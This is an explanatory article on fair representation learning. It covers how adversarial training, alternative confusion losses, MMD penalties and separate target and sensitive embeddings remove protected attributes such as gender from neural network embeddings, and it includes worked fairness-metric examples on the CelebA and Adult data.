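# Removing protected attributes from learned representations with adversarial training and separate embeddings

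## What does it mean for a representation to be independent of a protected attribute?

A neural network makes its predictions from internal numbers called a representation. When a network is trained to predict one thing about a person, such as a facial expression or the risk of default on a loan, its representation often also encodes that person's gender, race or age. Researchers in fair representation learning, a part of machine learning, change the training so that less of this information remains. They call a characteristic on which the prediction should not depend a protected attribute or a sensitive attribute.

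Most of the designs date from 2016 to 2021. Part of their appeal is that, as *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) points out, a network's representation is often used for tasks that nobody had specified at training, so removing the attribute once could reduce discrimination in all of them. There is also a legal motive. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, describes two theories of harm in US law in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Disparate treatment occurs when a decision uses race or sex or a stand-in for them, and disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking procedure gives groups different outcomes. Removing the attribute from a representation bears most directly on disparate treatment. Whether it also evens out the outcomes depends on definitions that need some care.

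### A network that predicts smiling

In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) trained a network to classify whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, including "Smiling" and "Male". Here the target Y is smiling and the protected attribute A is gender.

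The network takes in a 100-by-100-pixel image of a face. All its layers except the last form the encoder, which turns the pixels into a list of 512 numbers called the embedding, or representation, Z. The last layer, the classification head, uses Z to compute the probability that the face is smiling, and the more probable answer becomes the prediction, Ŷ. A network can also have several heads, or branches, on one encoder, each with its own task.

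Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Xu and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For a smiling face, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gave smiling a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Training calculates how the loss would change with each parameter of the head and the encoder, adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many batches of faces. The trained network classified 93.0% of the test faces correctly. The loss doesn't refer to gender, so it does nothing to keep gender out of the 512 numbers.

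### Why deleting the attribute fails

Deleting the gender column from a spreadsheet of loan applicants can still leave a model able to predict gender from the other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. Features that allow such predictions are called proxies. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the standard example of a postal code, which can stand in for ethnicity where neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated. Several features can also act as a proxy together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts a first name on a résumé, which can reveal gender on its own, with a browsing history, which does so only in combination. Deleting every proxy would also discard much information that a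 lender may legitimately want. Sharma's example is the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps to predict repayment but is also a fairly good indicator of age.

A photograph has no gender column to delete, but it can show features that correlate with gender, such as lipstick. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, found a correlation of -0.789 between CelebA's "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" labels, and of -0.667 between "Heavy Makeup" and "Male". (They also warn that "Male" records how somebody classified a face by its appearance, which may differ from how the person identifies. "Women" and "men" below are shorthand for those labels.) A classifier trained to detect smiling can respond to such features. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, used an image generator to add or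 remove makeup, stubble and other features while the mouth stayed nearly the same to the eye, and some of their smiling classifier's predictions flipped. The generator often changed the hair along with the makeup, so we can't attribute the effect to makeup alone.

Text embeddings can also reveal a protected attribute, even when it doesn't help with the task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. The data was evenly balanced for both race and sentiment, so race didn't help with the task. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, called an attacker, to predict the author's race from the embeddings. It was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the encoder was trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the attacker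 was right 71.5% of the time. The race labels were estimated partly from the words in the tweets, which makes race easier to predict from the embeddings, but attackers also predicted gender and age with about 60% accuracy, and annotators had determined those labels from user profiles.

Protected attributes can also be recovered from other kinds of network. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) found sex and age in networks trained only to recognise whose face it was. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a classifier recovered the gender in a patient's health record from a single vector exported from a large language model, with 76.9% accuracy compared with 50% by chance.

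A network's predictions may not depend on the attribute even when it can be recovered from the data. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which the attribute can be reconstructed from the data, from proxy use, the extent to which the proxy drives the predictions. For example, face photographs can reveal skin colour, but a model trained on them may not use that information. Removing the attribute from the embedding aims to eliminate proxy capacity, because no head can use an attribute that is absent from Z.

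### Three measures from one table

Judging whether removal has worked requires a measure of fairness, and three are in common use. For example, Xu and colleagues count 6,892 smiling and 5,354 non-smiling women in the CelebA test set, and 3,094 smiling and 4,620 non-smiling men. Denton and colleagues report their smiling classifier's error rates for each gender, and those rates imply the same proportions of smiling faces. The table below shows the result of applying the rates to the counts, rounded to whole faces.

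| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, predicted smiling | 6,549 | 2,748 |
| Smiling, predicted not smiling | 343 | 346 |
| Not smiling, predicted smiling | 886 | 552 |
| Not smiling, predicted not smiling | 4,468 | 4,068 |
| All faces | 12,246 | 7,714 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive: 56.3% for women and 40.1% for men.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive predictions at the same rate, that is, when P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The definition does not use the true labels. Here the classifier predicts a smile for 7,435 of 12,246 women (60.7%) and 3,300 of 7,714 men (42.8%), a parity gap of 17.9 percentage points.

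Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate in each group, so only people whose true label is positive count. The classifier correctly identifies 95.0% of smiling women and 88.8% of smiling men as smiling, a gap of 6.2 points. The criterion makes more sense for loans than for smiles, because people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

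Equalized odds, from the same paper, requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The classifier wrongly predicts a smile for 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men, a gap of 4.6 points. Its true positive rates differ by 6.2 points, so it fails both requirements.

If the classifier were perfect, both error gaps would vanish, but the parity gap would still be 16.2 points, the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, so any classifier that satisfies it must lose some accuracy. They also object that a bank could satisfy parity by lending to creditworthy people in one group and randomly chosen people in the other, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each group.

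Published fairness scores need checking because the same name can refer to different formulas. Xu and colleagues say they measure equal opportunity, but they add each group's accuracy on smiling faces to its accuracy on unsmiling ones and divide one group's total by the other's. The classifier in the table scores 99.1% out of a possible 100% by that formula, despite a 6-point gap in true positive rates. It misses fewer smiles among women than among men but more often labels unsmiling women as smiling, and the two differences nearly cancel in the score.

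### From independence to parity

An embedding Z is independent of A when it has the same distribution in both groups. For every set S of possible embeddings,

P(Z in S | A = 0) = P(Z in S | A = 1).

If a representation Z is independent of a protected attribute, knowing Z doesn't change the probability of the attribute. For example, women make up 61.4% of the CelebA test faces. If Z were independent of gender, the probability that a face is a woman's would still be 61.4%, whatever the 512 numbers in its embedding were.

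Independence is much stricter than a lack of correlation. Suppose two numbers in the representation are independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the attribute is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither number alone provides any information about the attribute, but together they determine it. A weak average association can also be misleading. Sharma describes a feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If those members are few, the overall association is weak, but a value of 1 still shows with certainty that a person belongs to the group.

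If Z is independent of the protected attribute, any head that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity. Such a head predicts "smiling" exactly when Z falls in some set S of embeddings. By independence, Z is equally likely to fall in S for both groups, so both have the same rate of positive predictions.

The argument doesn't depend on what the head predicts or how it was trained, so it covers a head built years later for a different target, and even one built to discriminate. Creager and colleagues rest their method on it, and Elazar and Goldberg prove a version in their appendix. The argument requires that the head receive only Z. Xu and colleagues also tested an "attribute-aware" network that adds the person's gender, age and race to the embedding before the last layer, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a network like that. The independence must also hold among the people the model is applied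 to, which independence among the training faces doesn't ensure.

Real embeddings are at best nearly independent, so it matters whether a little dependence means a little unfairness. The usual yardstick is mutual information, I(Z; A), which is zero exactly when Z and A are independent and, for two groups of equal size, can reach one bit. Earlier researchers had justified minimising it by the data processing inequality, according to which a prediction computed from Z can contain no more information about A than Z does. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, observed that this alone implies nothing about the parity gap, and supplied the missing theorem. For a binary attribute and any decision rule that acts on Z,

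I(Z; A) ≥ g(π, Δ),

where π is the share of people with A = 1, Δ is the parity gap, and g increases strictly with Δ. A ceiling on the information is therefore a ceiling on the gap, for every head at once. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) still builds on this result.

Even an embedding with little information about the protected attribute can allow a sizable parity gap, though. Suppose two groups are of equal size and an embedding contains 0.01 bits of information about which group a person belongs to, 1% of the maximum. A head on this embedding can still have a parity gap of nearly 12 percentage points, a difference that would matter to loan applicants.

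### Independence given the target

A weaker requirement is that Z be independent of A given Y. The embeddings of women and men must have the same distribution among smiling faces, and likewise among unsmiling faces, but the proportion who smile may differ between women and men. Applying the two steps from before to the smiling faces shows that the true positive rates are equal, and applying them to the unsmiling faces shows the same for the false positive rates. Every head that uses only Z therefore satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues similarly observe that if a single score is independent of A given Y, so is any prediction derived from it.

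An embedding of this kind can still reveal gender because it can reveal whether a person is smiling. Women make up 69.0% of the smiling test faces and 53.7% of the others, so an attacker who could detect only the smile would still have some information about gender. When base rates differ, a successful attack doesn't by itself show that conditional independence has failed.

Plain independence doesn't guarantee equalized odds either. If half of the women and half of the men smile, a single-number embedding that is 1 for smiling women and unsmiling men, and 0 for everyone else, is independent of gender. A head that reads 1 as "smiling" gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions, but it identifies all of the smiling women and none of the smiling men. In their appendix, Elazar and Goldberg infer equalized odds from parity on balanced data, and this example shows that the inference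 fails. Anyone removing an attribute therefore has to decide which kind of independence they want.

### Three designs, and what exists only in training

One design trains a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the attribute from a shared embedding Z, and trains the encoder to make the adversary fail. Another uses two embeddings, a target embedding for the prediction and a sensitive embedding for the attribute, and trains them to overlap as little as possible. Creager and colleagues instead reserve particular dimensions of one embedding for each attribute, so that a user can later delete the dimensions for gender, age or both.

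The adversary is used only during training. So is the decoder in Creager and colleagues' design, which rebuilds the input from the embedding to keep the embedding informative. Training requires attribute labels, but encoding a new photograph does not, which is useful where the law restricts collecting them. After training, the sensitive embedding or the reserved dimensions are usually discarded too. The encoder then maps a new face to the target embedding, and the prediction head uses that embedding to predict whether the face is smiling.

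## How does an adversary push the attribute out of an embedding?

In the adversarial design, the encoder, the prediction head and the adversary train together. When the adversary can tell women's embeddings from men's, its loss is low, and training changes the encoder to raise that loss.

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2016) was one of the first papers to use this method in fairness research. It was inspired by work on domain adaptation, the problem of making a network trained on one kind of image work on another. For example, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained networks on computer-generated digits and tested them on photographed house numbers. A classifier learned to predict which collection an image came from, and the encoder learned to make that classifier fail. The same procedure removes a protected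 attribute when the classifier instead predicts which of two groups a person belongs to.

### The objective and one training step

Let L_Y be the loss on the target and L_A the adversary's cross-entropy loss on the protected attribute. The objective is

min over encoder and head, max over adversary, of L_Y − λL_A.

The positive number λ sets the weight of removal relative to accuracy. Because L_A has a minus sign in front of it, maximising the expression over the adversary's parameters minimises L_A. The adversary therefore learns to predict gender as well as it can from the current embeddings, while training adjusts the encoder's parameters to raise L_A. If the encoder were trained only to raise L_A, it could do so trivially by mapping every face to the same embedding, as Edwards and Storkey point out. The target loss prevents this, as does the decoder in their version.

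In one training step, the encoder computes Z for a batch of faces, the head computes the probability of a smile, and the adversary computes the probability that the face is a woman's. With a step size μ, the three sets of parameters then change as follows:

- head ← head − μ ∂L_Y/∂head
- adversary ← adversary − μ ∂L_A/∂adversary
- encoder ← encoder − μ (∂L_Y/∂encoder − λ ∂L_A/∂encoder)

Only the encoder receives both gradients. If the sign before λ were a plus, this would be ordinary training on two tasks, and the encoder would learn to represent gender better.

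For example, suppose Z is a single number and the adversary computes the log-odds that a face is a woman's as uZ, with u = 0.5. One woman's face has Z = 2, so the log-odds are 1, the probability is 0.73 and the adversary's loss is 0.31. The gradient of that loss is −0.54 with respect to u and −0.13 with respect to Z. The adversary subtracts its gradient, so u rises and the probability for this face increases. The encoder's update has the opposite sign, so its parameters change to move Z down towards zero, where the adversary's probability would be 0.5. The target loss acts on Z at the same time, and if a high Z also helps to detect smiles, its gradient pushes Z back up.

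Standard software minimises one loss over all the parameters, but here the adversary minimises L_A while the encoder maximises it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. In the forward pass, the layer leaves Z unchanged. In the backward pass, which carries gradients from the losses back through the network, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The software can then minimise L_Y + L_A and produce the three updates above.

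### The trouble with maximising the adversary's error

The term −λL_A rewards every increase in the adversary's loss, without limit. With two groups of equal size, an adversary with no information about the group gives each one a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. An adversary that gives the true group a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so that embedding scores much better on the objective. But this adversary is systematically wrong, and swapping its two answers would give the true group a probability of 0.9, so the embedding still reveals gender.

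This could not last if the adversary reached its best parameters after every change to the encoder, because it would then swap the answers itself and its loss would fall to about 0.11. In practice the adversary often takes one small step for each step of the encoder. The encoder can gain by moving women's embeddings to where the men's were, and by moving them back once the adversary has caught up. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, demonstrated such circling in a miniature game in which the encoder, the adversary and the head had one weight each. With the head's weight held at zero, the other two rotated around the solution without reaching it. (When they gave the adversary a different form, which squares the embedding, training did converge, so circling isn't inevitable.)

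They also point out a problem that arises with three groups. Suppose the adversary gives the true group a probability of 0.33 and the others 0.17 and 0.5. Its loss is the same as if it had given all three 0.33, although the uneven output contains more information.

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, rejected gradient reversal because it penalises correct classifications, when what they wanted was an uninformative classifier. They used a confusion loss instead, which Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, had introduced for domain adaptation. If the adversary gives probabilities q₁ to q_K to the K values of the attribute, the encoder minimises

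L_conf = −(1/K) Σ log q_k,

which is the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and a uniform distribution. The output (0.1, 0.9) scores (2.30 + 0.11)/2 = 1.20. The uniform output (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.69, the lowest possible value. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confidently wrong adversary costs the encoder as much as a confidently right one.

Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy loss has the same minimum. It is log K minus the entropy of the adversary's output, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The loss is 0.37 for the output (0.1, 0.9) and 0 for the uniform output.

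The losses differ in how strongly they push the attribute out of the embedding. The table gives the derivative of the encoder's loss with respect to the adversary's log-odds for the true group. Training lowers those log-odds when the derivative is positive and raises them when it is negative. "Swapped labels" is an alternative described by Ganin and Lempitsky, in which the encoder minimises the adversary's cross-entropy against the wrong labels.

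| Adversary's probability for the true group | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Swapped labels | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Confusion loss | 0.49 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |

Gradient reversal pushes least when the adversary predicts the attribute correctly with near certainty, which is when the embedding most needs to change. It pushes hardest when the adversary is already wrong. Swapping the labels in the encoder's loss fixes the weak push. According to *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017), this has the same fixed point as gradient reversal but gives stronger gradients, although Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from it. Only the confusion and maximum-entropy losses stop pushing when the adversary's predicted probability reaches 0.5 and reverse direction beyond it.

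Neither of these losses can train the adversary. An adversary that minimised the confusion loss would learn to output 0.5 for every face, whatever Z contained, which would leave the encoder with no training signal. The adversary therefore keeps its ordinary classification loss, which must not update the encoder because it would train the encoder to represent gender. Tzeng and colleagues alternate between the two losses, each updating only its own parameters. Alvi and colleagues' procedure trains the adversary until its loss stops improving, then takes a step on the target loss plus 0.1 times the confusion loss. They also gave rarer classes more weight, so that an adversary with no information about the attribute would output nearly uniform probabilities even when the groups differ in size.

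Roy and Boddeti note that the encoder's loss uses no attribute labels, so the encoder can also learn from people whose attribute nobody recorded. The adversary still needs some labelled examples. Alvi and colleagues used a separate adversary branch for each attribute and could take the labelled examples for each from a different dataset.

The evidence that the change of loss helps is mixed. Roy and Boddeti tried to remove information about which of five directions the light came from in embeddings of face photographs. An attacker recovered the direction 40% of the time, compared with 57% under the older method of maximising the adversary's error, and the person could be identified from either embedding 89% of the time. They also used the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from 1994 census records whether someone's income is above or below $50,000. There, the change lowered the attacker's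 accuracy on gender only from 67.7% to 65.5%. Two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, so always answering "man" does about as well as either attacker.

### The adversary's loss as an estimate of information

The mutual information between the embedding and the attribute is

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing Z and H(A|Z) is what remains afterwards. An adversary's average cross-entropy is never lower than H(A|Z), and equals it only when the adversary's probabilities are exactly right. It follows that

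I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − L_A.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) based their method on this decomposition. The exact probabilities of the attribute given Z are unknown, so they used the adversary's probabilities instead. They trained the encoder with both an entropy term and gradient reversal.

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the information about A in Z, so a high adversary loss doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Suppose half of the people are women and Z is a single bit, equal to 1 for 80% of women and 20% of men. Using natural logarithms, H(A) is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The best adversary assigns a probability of 0.8 to the more likely gender given Z. Its loss is 0.500, so the embedding contains 0.193 nats of information about gender. An adversary that assigns only 0.6 has a loss of 0.592, which gives a bound of 0.101 nats, about half the true figure.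 One that assigns 0.99 is overconfident, and its loss of 0.929 gives a bound below zero. The embedding is the same in all three cases, and a head that predicts a smile whenever Z is 1 has a parity gap of 60 percentage points.

An adversary can also be too simple to find the information. In the earlier example, two coin flips reveal the attribute only in combination. An adversary that uses only a weighted sum of the two numbers can do no better than chance, so its loss is 0.693 and the bound is zero.

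The theorem of Gupta and colleagues needs an upper bound on the information an embedding contains about the attribute, but an adversary gives only a lower bound. A high adversary loss can mean either that the attribute is gone or that the adversary is weak. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, warns that removal is often incomplete and that attackers trained afterwards can still recover the attribute.

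### An adversary that reads only the prediction

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the network's predicted probability instead of the embedding. The adversary sees only this probability for demographic parity, and also sees the true label Y for equalized odds. For equal opportunity, it trains only on examples with one value of Y. They proved that the prediction is independent of the attribute A if even the best possible adversary has a loss no lower than H(A), the entropy of A. A weaker adversary supports only a weaker conclusion. For example, a linear adversary can remove only a linear relationship between the prediction and the attribute.

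They also changed the update. In place of the target gradient minus a multiple of the adversary's, they use

∇L_Y − proj(∇L_Y onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where α plays the part of λ. The middle term subtracts the component of the target gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Suppose the network has two parameters, ∇L_Y is (3, 4), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection the update is (2, 4). Training steps in the opposite direction, so a unit step changes the adversary's loss by about −2, which helps the adversary. The projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 4). A unit step against that raises the adversary's loss by 1 and still lowers the target loss. The price is that the projection removes the shared component whatever its sign. If ∇L_Y had been (−3, 4), improving the target would already have hurt the adversary, and the projection would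 have thrown that free gain away.

In a synthetic example, Zhang and colleagues gave a predictor the protected attribute and a noisy measurement that correlated with it. Ordinary training put a weight of 0.7 on each. With an adversary for demographic parity, the weights became 0.6 on the measurement and −0.6 on the attribute. The predictor was using the attribute to cancel the attribute's effect on the measurement, an effect that would have remained if the attribute had been deleted from the inputs.

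On the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute and equalized odds as the goal, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap between men and women in true positive rates fell from 8.3 percentage points to 1.1, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5. The true positive gap narrowed because the model identified fewer high-earning men, 57% instead of 63%, while its rate for high-earning women stayed at 55%. It also labelled more low-earning women as high earners, 313 instead of 120.

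An adversary that reads the prediction rather than the embedding Z protects only that prediction. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved that with their fairness objectives and an optimal adversary, this amounts to adding that prediction's fairness gap to the loss as a penalty. It does not guarantee fairness for a new head trained on the same Z. In their tests on new targets, an adversary that read Z generally gave fairer results.

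### Matching the adversary to a fairness measure

Madras and colleagues considered a company that sells embeddings to customers, some of whom don't care about fairness while others may want to discriminate. The adversary represents the worst of these customers. Their method, LAFTR, changes what the adversary maximises so that its score limits the unfairness of every head.

For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the share of women it classifies correctly plus the share of men it classifies correctly, minus 1. An adversary that does no better than chance scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best adversary's score is an upper bound on the parity gap of any head, because any head can be turned into an adversary. If the head predicts a smile more often for women, the adversary answers "woman" when the head predicts a smile and "man" when it doesn't. If the head predicts a smile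 more often for men, the adversary gives the opposite answers. This adversary's score equals the head's parity gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label Y, and the score is the sum of two such terms, one for each value of Y. This sum bounds the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates. Equal opportunity uses only one of the two terms.

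The adversary receives Y as well as Z because men and women smile at different rates in the CelebA faces, so a smile helps predict gender. If the adversary received only Z, training would push the encoder to remove information about smiling, making the head less accurate. When the adversary also has Y, information about the smile in Z doesn't improve its prediction. Training then pushes the encoder to remove only the information about gender that Y doesn't already provide.

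Madras and colleagues also argue against cross-entropy when the groups differ in size, because it averages over everyone and so gives a small group little weight. In their example, 5% of people have A = 1, and Z is a single bit that equals 1 for 40% of that group and about 3% of the rest. A head that uses Z as its prediction has a parity gap of 36.8 points. An adversary trained with cross-entropy estimates a probability of only 0.4 that a person with Z = 1 is in the small group, so its yes-or-no prediction is always A = 0 and shows no gap between the groups. The LAFTR score is the full 0.368. The criticism is slightly too strong, since the cross-entropy adversary's probabilities do differ between the two values of Z. But they carry only about 0.03 nats of information about A, so removing a large gap improves the encoder's objective only a little.

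On the Adult data, each LAFTR objective tended to give the best accuracy when the gap in its target fairness measure was small. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They also acknowledge that their score can be difficult to optimise by gradient steps.

The fairness measure can be chosen more simply, through the adversary's training data. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) kept gradient reversal and ordinary cross-entropy and varied only the examples the adversary was trained on. If it is trained on people with both values of the target Y, the encoder has to remove the attribute from everyone's embeddings, which leads towards demographic parity. If it is trained only on people with Y = 1, the encoder has to remove the attribute only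 from their embeddings, which corresponds to equal opportunity.

Their experiment again used the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and they averaged each result over ten runs. Without an adversary, the accuracy was 82.3% and the parity gap was 19.1 points. The rate of correct predictions differed between men and women by 5.9 points among high earners and 10.8 among low earners. An adversary trained only on high earners did most to close the gap among high earners, and one trained only on low earners did most to close it among low earners. Training the adversary on both groups improved all the measures.

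Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women produced much fairer models than using the dataset's own two-to-one ratio. Results also varied less between runs, but accuracy fell more. Just 500 examples with attribute labels, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect in most cases, which is useful where such labels are expensive or sensitive. However, an adversary enforces independence only in the sample it receives, whose mix of high and low earners may differ from the population's.

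In *One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) also aimed for equal error rates, but they multiplied the adversary's loss on each example by the head's error on that example. Training therefore pushes the encoder hardest to hide the attribute where the head is wrong.

### Penalties that need no adversary

A penalty can also measure the difference between the groups directly. The simplest version adds to the loss the distance between women's average embedding and men's. Ganin and Lempitsky describe matching averages as a first-order approximation to their own method. A penalty on the correlation between each number in Z and the attribute has the same limit, since every such correlation is zero in the example of the two coin flips.

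Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, goes further by comparing averages after a transformation that also captures differences in spread and shape. It has no second network to train, so it avoids the cycling that can occur when an encoder and an adversary train against each other. Edwards and Storkey called it the main alternative to an adversary and said it was not yet clear when to prefer each.

A low MMD doesn't guarantee that the attribute is hard to recover. In one comparison on health insurance records, with age as the protected attribute, Madras and colleagues cut the MMD between the groups from 0.0011 to 0.000034 by adding a decoder to a model. An attacker predicted the attribute with 78.6% accuracy before the change and 78.7% after it. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%.

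### Keeping the training stable

Edwards and Storkey identified the central difficulty, which is that the encoder's gradients are weak if the adversary is too good and uninformative if it is too poor. The 0.99 column of the table shows the first problem for gradient reversal. The second arises because the gradients point away from a boundary that has little to do with the attribute. By default, Edwards and Storkey alternated strictly, updating the adversary on one batch and everything else on the next. They also tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy was above a threshold such as 90%, and skipping the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes improved results.

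Gradient reversal allows the encoder and adversary to update in the same step, but the adversary still has to adapt as the encoder changes. A larger step size can help it learn faster. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses separate optimisers and gives the adversary a step size five times the encoder's. Alvi and colleagues raised the step size of their classification layers tenfold.

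Another is to start gently. An untrained adversary's gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ from 0 to 1 during training according to

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. By this formula λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by halfway. Zhang and colleagues let α grow with the square root of the number of steps while they shrank the step size. Before they did so, training often got stuck, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. Even then they called the method "often touchy", since poor settings made it diverge quickly.

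Adel and colleagues describe mode collapse, in which the embedding confuses the adversary but represents only a small part of the data well. This failure may not be visible in the losses. To counter it, they filled each batch with examples as different from one another as possible.

No formula gives the right λ. Too low a value leaves the attribute in the embedding, while too high a value destroys information the head uses for its predictions. The scale also depends on the loss, so Alvi and colleagues' weight of 0.1 on a confusion loss isn't comparable with a λ of 0.1 in gradient reversal. Researchers usually train models at many values of λ and plot accuracy against a fairness gap. Madras and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 4 and took the median of seven runs at each. They then kept the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting beats on both accuracy and fairness. Training doesn't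 determine which point on the front to use, so researchers must decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

### The forms in use in 2025 and 2026

Gradient reversal remains the usual method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses a layout similar to that of Beutel and colleagues, with a shared encoder, a head that predicts a hiring score, and a gender head behind a reversal layer. It chooses λ from a Pareto front and tests the design on nine sets of text embeddings. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses a reversal layer with a language model and cites the lack of alternating steps as the layer's advantage.

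*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adapts the idea to a model that is pretrained before the attribute to remove is known. To get predictions for a new table, the user supplies labelled example rows and designates the sensitive column, such as gender. Pretraining treats a random column as sensitive in each task and uses a single head behind a reversal layer to predict it, which avoids training a separate adversary for every attribute. Choosing columns at random could degrade the embeddings in general, since almost any column might become a target for removal. The design therefore takes the sensitive column out of the ordinary input and supplies it separately for the example rows, to indicate what the model should suppress in the current task. The row that needs a prediction doesn't have to include the sensitive value.

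Some systems use several adversaries. *EMO-Debias* (2025) compares methods for removing gender information from systems that recognise emotion in speech. One of them uses three adversaries, with a penalty that keeps their internal representations from overlapping. The penalty is meant to make each adversary detect different traces of gender, so that the encoder can't fool them all by hiding only one trace.

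Recent work also questions removal that ignores the target label. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) warns that in recommender systems, such removal may destroy legitimate signals about what people like that correlate strongly with a demographic attribute. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) raises the same concern about diagnosis, because the adversarial loss treats all information about the sensitive group as undesirable, whether it is a spurious shortcut or a real clinical sign. The paper keeps the reversal coefficient at zero for the first five epochs (passes through the training data) and tests gradient reversal both alone and with an equalized-odds method, which takes the true diagnosis into account.

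## How are separate target and sensitive embeddings trained?

An adversary can only remove the sensitive attribute from an embedding, so the two-embedding design adds a second embedding to encode it. After some shared layers, the network splits into two branches. One produces the target embedding, from which a head predicts the target label, such as whether a face is smiling. The other produces the sensitive embedding, from which a second head predicts the sensitive attribute, such as gender. In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that encoding the attribute in the sensitive embedding would limit how much of it leaks into the target embedding.

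Adding a sensitive embedding doesn't by itself remove the attribute from the target embedding, because both can hold the same information. The sensitive embedding helps most when some part of training needs the attribute. For example, a decoder that reconstructs faces needs information about beards and makeup. If the sensitive embedding supplies it, the target embedding doesn't have to. *FairDRL-ST* (2025), a method for predicting mobility, gives its decoder the true attribute directly, along with the non-sensitive part of the embedding. Sarhan and colleagues' network has no decoder, so it relies on its extra losses to keep gender out of the target embedding.

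### Four losses

For each number in an embedding, the branch outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the number at random from the normal distribution they define. The network then minimises

L_T + L_S + λ_E L_E + λ_OD L_OD.

L_T is the cross-entropy loss of the target head, which predicts smiling from the target embedding Z_T. Gradients of L_T update the target head, the target branch and the shared layers.

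L_S is the cross-entropy loss of the sensitive head, which predicts gender from the sensitive embedding Z_S. Its gradient updates the sensitive head and branch but not the shared layers, which also feed the target branch. The sensitive branch can therefore use only the gender information that the shared layers already encode.

L_E is the maximum-entropy loss of Roy and Boddeti, computed from the sensitive head's output when it receives the target embedding.

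L_OD compares the distribution of each embedding with a fixed distribution called a prior. If the embeddings have two numbers each, the prior for Z_T has its mean at (1, 0) and the prior for Z_S at (0, 1), with a spread of 1 in every direction. These two means are orthogonal, or at right angles. For a number whose prior mean is m, the penalty is

½(σ² + (μ − m)² − 1 − log σ²).

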